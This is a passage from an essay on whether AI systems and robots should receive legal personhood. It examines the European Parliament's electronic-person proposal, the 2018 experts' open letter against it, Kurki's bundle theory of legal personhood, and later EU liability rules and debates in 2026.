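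A project at the Max Planck Institute also aims to deter AI systems, but by building a mechanism for legal compliance into them in advance. It treats the systems as unpunishable, like children, and would punish the humans who failed to install the mechanism or who delegated tasks carelessly. Kurki accepts that programmers should be held responsible for AI systems they deliberately designed to commit crimes. He also takes seriously John Danaher's worry about a "retribution gap", in which punishing a robot does not satisfy the public, who look for a human scapegoat. Kurki concedes that satisfying the public might require punishing a human as well as the robot.

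### The rights argument

According to the argument from rights, any AI system with ultimate value has a claim to the law's protection, even if it cannot sign a contract or obey a law. This argument does not depend on anyone being injured. Kurki holds that only AI systems with ultimate value could be purely passive legal persons, as infants are.

The protection the system should have would depend on its characteristics. Kurki suggests that a robot with a body could have rights against physical injury. If it could also make its own decisions, the law could protect its self-determination by letting it own property, make contracts and go to court.

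The first premise is the difficult one, because someone has to establish that the system has ultimate value. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant add that humans have no obligation to build machines with moral claims and could decide not to. This is a reason to design machines cautiously, but it would not help a robot that could suffer if somebody had built it anyway. Even if that robot had ultimate value, this would not settle whether the law should make it a legal person or only forbid cruelty to it, as the imaginary Robot Welfare Act does.

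Neither argument entails the other. Companies owe damages even though they have no feelings, and infants, who don't owe damages, still have rights. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* stresses that letting an AI system act independently in commerce does not imply that it has ultimate value, because the purpose may be to improve economic efficiency or allocate risk. Conversely, a robot that could feel pain might still be unable to follow legal rules or have no money to compensate its victims.

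The two grounds can conflict, though Kurki does not develop this point. Reprogramming a trading system that feels nothing is a repair, or at most a way to deter other systems. If the system had ultimate value, reprogramming might seriously injure it, and destroying it might be comparable to an execution. A legislature that had introduced AI liability for purely practical reasons would then have to reconsider its sanctions.

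Public debate often conflates liability and rights as grounds for AI personhood. *Should AIs be people too*, a Future of Life Institute page that opposes AI personhood, cites a June 2026 poll in which 11% of registered voters said that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for "legal rights or personhood". A voter who wanted robots to be liable for accidents but thought they had no moral claims would have had trouble answering.

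### What paragraph 59(f) could mean

Paragraph 59(f) belongs to the responsibility context, and its second half, which covers robots that deal independently with third parties, belongs to the commercial context. Parliament's reasons for both were instrumental, and the paragraph does not require robots to have ultimate value.

Kurki discussed the paragraph briefly in 2018 and found that it could mean two different things. On the strongest reading, it would make the robot a separate legal person. It could equally describe an intermediate status in which a human could, for example, cancel the robot's decisions. Kurki places this second version at the middle level of independency.

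Some later work considers intermediate statuses. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) uses the Bundle Theory to examine a proposal, inspired by German civil law, to give AI systems partial legal capacity. Diana Mocanu now leads the research on artificial agency in Kurki's project, according to the University of Helsinki's *People*.

The power to cancel a robot's decisions would be useful if the robot had ordered goods by mistake, but it would not help after an accident, which cannot be undone. For accidents, the responsibility dimension is the relevant one. Kurki has not applied it to paragraph 59(f) in the works discussed here, but doing so shows that the paragraph leaves open whether the owner would remain liable alongside the robot or the robot alone would be liable.

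Suppose a delivery robot has a fund of €200,000 and causes €500,000 of harm, either by injuring a pedestrian or by setting fire to a warehouse. The owner is solvent, and there is no other insurance. If the owner remains liable, the fund pays first and the owner pays the remaining €300,000.

| Harm of €500,000 | Who is liable | Fund pays | Owner pays | Victim's loss | Effect of paragraph 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
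| Personal injury | Fund and owner | €200,000 | €300,000 | €0 | Allowed |
| Personal injury | Fund only | €200,000 | €0 | €300,000 | Rules out a legal cap at €200,000 |
| Property damage | Fund and owner | €200,000 | €300,000 | €0 | Allowed |
| Property damage | Fund only | €200,000 | €0 | €300,000 | Allows a cap |

If only the fund is liable, the owner saves €300,000 at the victim's expense. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared this kind of shield for owners. Parliament was willing to consider it for the warehouse. Paragraph 52 makes an exception for property damage, and another option in paragraph 59 would limit the liability of an owner who contributes to a fund.

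Paragraph 52 rules out a law that limits the pedestrian's damages to €200,000 merely because a robot hit her. A legislature might try to avoid this rule by letting her claim the full €500,000, but only from the robot. Her damages would then be formally unlimited, and although the robot might be unable to pay them, so might a careless cyclist. Still, this would defeat the apparent purpose of paragraph 52, because the owner would escape liability only because the law had made the robot liable instead.

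In all four cases the fund is empty afterwards. The next person the robot injured would have to rely on the owner, or on a rule requiring someone to refill the fund. Compulsory insurance that covered each accident up to €500,000 would pay both victims in full without the robot having to be a legal person.

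## The experts' open letter and its arguments

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, also thought that insurance would help victims more than electronic personhood would. She argued this in a 2016 study for the European Parliament, and in March 2018 she wrote an open letter asking the European Commission not to create the status.

### Who wrote the letter and who signed it

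The Commission was drafting its first communication on AI and robotics, and Nevejans feared it might propose legal personhood for robots. Nevejans (2018) told colleagues in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* that she had modelled her letter on one of Elon Musk's and that more than 100 people had already signed it.

The letter is dated 5 April 2018. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) reports 156 signatories, and Delcker (2018) writes in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* that they came from 14 European countries. The count had reached 162 by 13 April, according to Hansens's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, and 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018).

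The signatories included robotics researchers such as Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila, as well as lawyers, health specialists, business leaders and politicians, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They did not all sign for the same reasons. One signatory, writing on the RENFORCE Blog, signed after a seminar in Utrecht, having concluded that Parliament should have studied robotics more thoroughly and drafted paragraph 59(f) more cautiously. That view does not depend on the letter's claims about human rights or companies.

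The signatories did ask for EU rules on robots that would encourage innovation and protect users and third parties. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reprints the whole letter.

Mady Delvaux, who had drafted Parliament's report, replied on 13 April that the experts had read only part of it. Parliament had merely asked the Commission to study the implications of electronic personhood, and she herself preferred the risk management approach in paragraph 53. She told Delcker that Parliament might eventually conclude that the status "is not a good idea". Her description of the text is accurate, but it doesn't answer the letter, since experts may reasonably advise the Commission on what to conclude.

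### Nevejans's earlier study

Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned the 2016 study *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, and Nevejans was its only author. Nevejans (2016) called robot personhood "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". *Legal Personhood for AI* (Dešić, 2025) attributes this verdict to Parliament's Policy Department C, which supervised and published the study. A reader might therefore think that the study and the open letter rejected the idea independently, although the same lawyer, Nevejans, wrote both.

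Nevejans criticised the May 2016 draft, which still included rights for electronic persons and payments to robots. She asked whether a military robot could refuse to cross dangerous ground, a farm robot could demand leave, or a care robot could insist on a salary before looking after an elderly person. She argued that nobody would buy robots that could do such things.

The committee removed both the rights and the payments in January 2017, possibly prompted by Nevejans' study. Pinsent Masons' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws* points out that Parliament kept electronic persons despite the study, but the version it kept differed somewhat from the one she had criticized.

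### Whether robots' abilities were overrated

The signatories begin with Parliament's reason for considering electronic persons, which they take to be a belief that nobody could prove who was liable for damage by autonomous, self-learning robots. They call this belief false and blame it on an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities" of advanced robots, shallow ideas about how robots learn, and science fiction. If victims can prove that a human is liable, the law does not need a new kind of person to bear that liability.

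One could reply that Parliament placed the status "in the long run", so the limits of robots in 2018 are weak evidence of whether it would ever be useful. Nevejans had also conceded in 2016 that the cause of an accident may be harder to find when a robot learns by itself, but she still thought that only humans should be liable, through insurance. She therefore disagreed with Parliament partly about whether proof would be difficult or impossible.

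Kate Darling, a robot ethics expert who did not sign the letter, told Gizmodo that cats also make autonomous decisions, but nobody holds them legally responsible for those decisions. Her argument doesn't depend on what robots can do, so it would also apply to a robot much cleverer than any that existed in 2018, as long as the law could make somebody else pay.

Kurki quotes paragraph 59(f) in his 2018 article but does not mention the letter, so any assessment of the letter based on his theory is an application of the theory, not his own reply. His view of AI's capabilities was largely the same as the signatories'. He believed no existing AI met any of his conditions for holding rights, duties or competences, and doubted that even share-trading algorithms could count as parties to a contract. But he expected AI systems to become sophisticated enough at some point.

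That point now looks much closer, and AI may have reached it for some conditions. In 2026 AI agents carry out long tasks without a human approving each step, and it is often easiest to explain what an agent does by referring to its goal and what it has found out. Kurki borrows this approach, the intentional stance, from Dennett. An agent that can read a contract and plan around its terms may be capable of having duties and competences if it also keeps to those terms reliably, but this would not settle whether it has ultimate value.

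More capable AI agents weaken the open letter's complaint that Parliament exaggerated what machines could do, but they do not show that Parliament was right about liability. If an agent orders the wrong goods or damages a customer's files in a way nobody foresaw, the customer can usually still find the company that deployed it.

### The natural-person model

The signatories next reject three existing models for a robot's legal status. They argue that a status modelled on that of a natural person would give the robot human rights, including rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship. This would conflict with the rights of humans and so contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

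James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that this argument was circular because it amounts to claiming that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. He added that if the signatories meant only that robots' rights might conflict with those of humans, the same is true of all rights. Nevejans's example of a care robot strengthens the argument, because a machine entitled to withhold its work could leave an elderly person without care, but the example depends on the robot having a right to a salary.

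Nothing in paragraph 59(f) would give a robot citizenship. The open letter's argument has a gap because, in Kurki's theory, the incidents of legal personhood are separable, so an entity can have some without the others. A robot that owes damages needs some way to hold money, and probably standing in court so that a victim can sue it. It doesn't need citizenship, just as a company doesn't need a right to physical integrity.

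The signatories could answer that legal statuses tend to expand. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, warns that companies have at times used their personhood to claim rights and deflect responsibility, and robots' owners might do the same on their robots' behalf. This risk is a reason to write a narrow statute that lists the rights an electronic person does not have, but it doesn't show that an entity with a duty to pay damages must also have human rights.

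The argument also does not cover robots that could suffer. Hughes agreed with the signatories that the robots of 2018 had no moral standing, but objected that the letter seemed to rule out rights for any future robot. Under Kurki's theory, a robot with ultimate value could have some protections without having all human rights.

### The company model

According to the letter, the status of a company presupposes "human persons behind the legal person" who act for it and run it, and a robot has none. Nevejans had made the same argument in 2016. If a human stands behind the robot, she argued, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. If no human does, a machine without consciousness or a will of its own would have to act in law by itself, which she thought impossible then and probably for a long time to come.

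The first half of the dilemma is too broad, because it also applies to companies. A company is a fiction with humans behind it, yet it achieves a good deal by keeping its debts separate from those of its owners. An electronic person could do the same for a robot's debts, though this does not show that it would be desirable.

The open letter's signatories considered humans essential to a company. This view is vulnerable to Bayern's argument that US law allows a company to continue with no members and an AI in charge.

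Kurki's theory nevertheless supports part of what Nevejans wrote. As long as an owner can take the robot's money back, the robot resembles the Roman slave with a *peculium*, and its legal platform only extends the owner's personhood. This is close to Nevejans's empty fiction. If nobody can take the money back, Kurki would say that the robot could be a legal person, but Nevejans would not. The disagreement then becomes practical, since Kurki also wrote that perhaps nobody should create AI systems with complete legal independence.

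### The trust model

In a trust, a trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit or for a purpose. French and German law have similar arrangements, the *fiducie* and the *Treuhand*. The signatories consider trusts too complex and specialised for robots, and doubt that a trust would settle who is liable. In the English text that UP' Magazine printed, they add that a trust "would still imply the existence of a human being as a last resort", namely the trustee.

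The open letter rejects the company model because a robot has no human behind it, and the trust model because a robot would have one. These objections can be reconciled if they are meant to show that a robot either lacks the human it needs or has one who makes its personhood pointless. But a human representative does not make personhood pointless. Kurki's infant, Mari, owns a house that she cannot sell herself. The lawyer Jacob Turner, whom Dešić discusses, notes that people in a coma act in law through representatives, and that some legal systems treat temples and rivers as persons although humans look after their affairs.

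The argument about liability is more persuasive. A trust for a delivery robot would set aside some money for victims, but it would not settle who pays once that money runs out.

Even if all three objections succeeded, they would not support the letter's conclusion that every possible status is inappropriate. Parliament had asked in recital AC whether robots might need a new legal category. Under the Bundle Theory, lawmakers could create one by choosing its incidents one at a time instead of copying a whole set from humans, companies or trusts.

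Some signatories made a better argument to journalists. Nevejans told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers", and Sharkey called the proposal a "slimy way" for them to escape it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant had worked out this objection in detail the year before. It applies even if robots are as capable as Parliament imagined and the law can make them persons.

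### What the EU chose instead

The EU might have lacked the power to create electronic persons even if the Commission had wanted them. At the Utrecht seminar, the legal scholar Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU's treaties allowed it. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union permits the EU to harmonise national laws for the internal market, but according to the RENFORCE Blog, an entirely new civil law regime for robots would have been hard to base on it.

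In March 2018 the Commission set up an independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personhood for the purposes of liability. The group cited the open letter as evidence of how controversial the idea was, but did not adopt its argument about human rights. It accepted that a robot could be a person without having all the rights of a human or even of a company. It added that such a person could in theory have only duties, but that this would be useless in practice if the person had no assets.

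The group's main example is a fully autonomous car that is itself liable for accidents. Somebody would have to insure the car or give it money. If the funds were too small, victims would try to sue whoever benefited from the car, which the group called "piercing the electronic veil". If the funds were enough to pay victims as much as the existing rules did, making the car a person would be a formality. This is a stronger case against paragraph 59(f) than anything in the letter, because the group accepts that the status is legally possible and considers what a victim would gain from it.

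The group recommended strict liability for the operator, whom it defined as the person who controls the risk of using the technology and benefits from it. The operator would be strictly liable where the technology could typically cause significant harm, as with delivery robots on public streets. A self-driving car may have two operators, the owner who decides where it goes and a company that continuously updates its software and maps. The group would hold liable whichever has more control over the risk. It expressly took no position on future company law, including whether an AI could sit on a company's board. Its conclusion therefore covers Kurki's responsibility context but leaves much of the commercial context open.

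Parliament changed course in its resolution of 20 October 2020, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*. It asked for a regulation on claims against the operators of AI systems and stated that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Members adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. In 2017, Parliament had voted to keep electronic persons on the list by a margin of only 28 votes.

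Papakonstantinou and De Hert, in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, called this reversal a mistake. They argued that a "digital person" would give someone harmed by an AI system one identifiable, nearby opponent, where the victim might otherwise face a chain of developers and operators in several countries. Each branch of law could then develop its own rules for such persons, as it has for companies. They also argued that an AI system's lack of a human conscience is no reason to deny it personhood, since companies lack one too.

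They are right about conscience. But a law that names one operator as liable also gives the victim a single party to sue, who is more likely to have money. Papakonstantinou and De Hert admit that legal personhood could help people escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars, and suggest that it should perhaps not be available there. That would exclude one of the cases Parliament most wanted to solve.

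In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove claims based on fault. The Commission confirmed in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. Baeyaert attributes the withdrawal to a lack of agreement among member states and resistance from industry, and describes it as a turn away from electronic personhood. That description seems mistaken, because the proposal concerned the liability of humans and companies and would not have made any AI system a person.

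On 23 October 2024, the EU adopted a new directive to replace the Product Liability Directive of 1985. Under the new directive, software counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise while it still controls the product, for instance through updates. Dešić adds that manufacturers must disclose relevant evidence and that courts may presume causation in certain cases. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

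These changes address much of Parliament's 2017 concern that victims could not prove a defect in a robot that had changed its own behaviour. But if a robot without any defect injures a pedestrian and its operator was careful, the pedestrian still depends on national law, because the EU has not enacted the general strict liability for operators that its experts recommended.

### The dispute in 2026

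In June 2026 Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, argued against AI personhood in a response that month. He noted that even Milei saw "real risks" in letting AI systems exercise independent judgement in unpredictable environments.

Brakel quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears successful corporations that have no human behind them but lobby politicians and sue people. In 2018 the signatories had argued that the company model could not fit a robot because no humans would be behind it, whereas Harari sees the absence of humans as a reason not to let the model be applied. Kurki has similar misgivings about AI Inc., an imaginary company that keeps trading after its founder has withdrawn.

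Brakel also distinguishes "thin" personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from "thick" personhood, which includes political rights. He objects to AI voters because someone could copy a system thousands of times overnight, and each copy might claim a vote. This objection doesn't apply to thin personhood. If Kurki's distinction between an entity and its legal platform can be extended to copies, a legislature could give a thousand copies one shared platform, with one set of assets and debts. Copying would still cause trouble if each copy had its own platform, because a company could spread its risks across many systems with little money.

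Brakel also draws too sharp a contrast between corporations and AI agents. He writes that every decision of a corporation can be traced to an identifiable human director, whereas an AI agent can do things that no human specifically authorised. Kurki observed in 2018 that a company's actions usually cannot all be attributed to one officer, because they also depend on its decision-making structures as a whole. Companies already create some of the uncertainty about responsibility that Brakel fears from AI, and the law deals with it by making the company, and sometimes its directors, pay.

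Pope Leo XIV raised a similar concern in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute quotes. He wrote that AI systems do not "bear responsibility for consequences" and insisted that those who design and deploy them must remain accountable.

A law could create electronic persons and still keep humans accountable by making both the robot and its operator liable. Even then, an injured pedestrian might sue the robot first, find its fund empty, and only later learn that she could have sued the operator.
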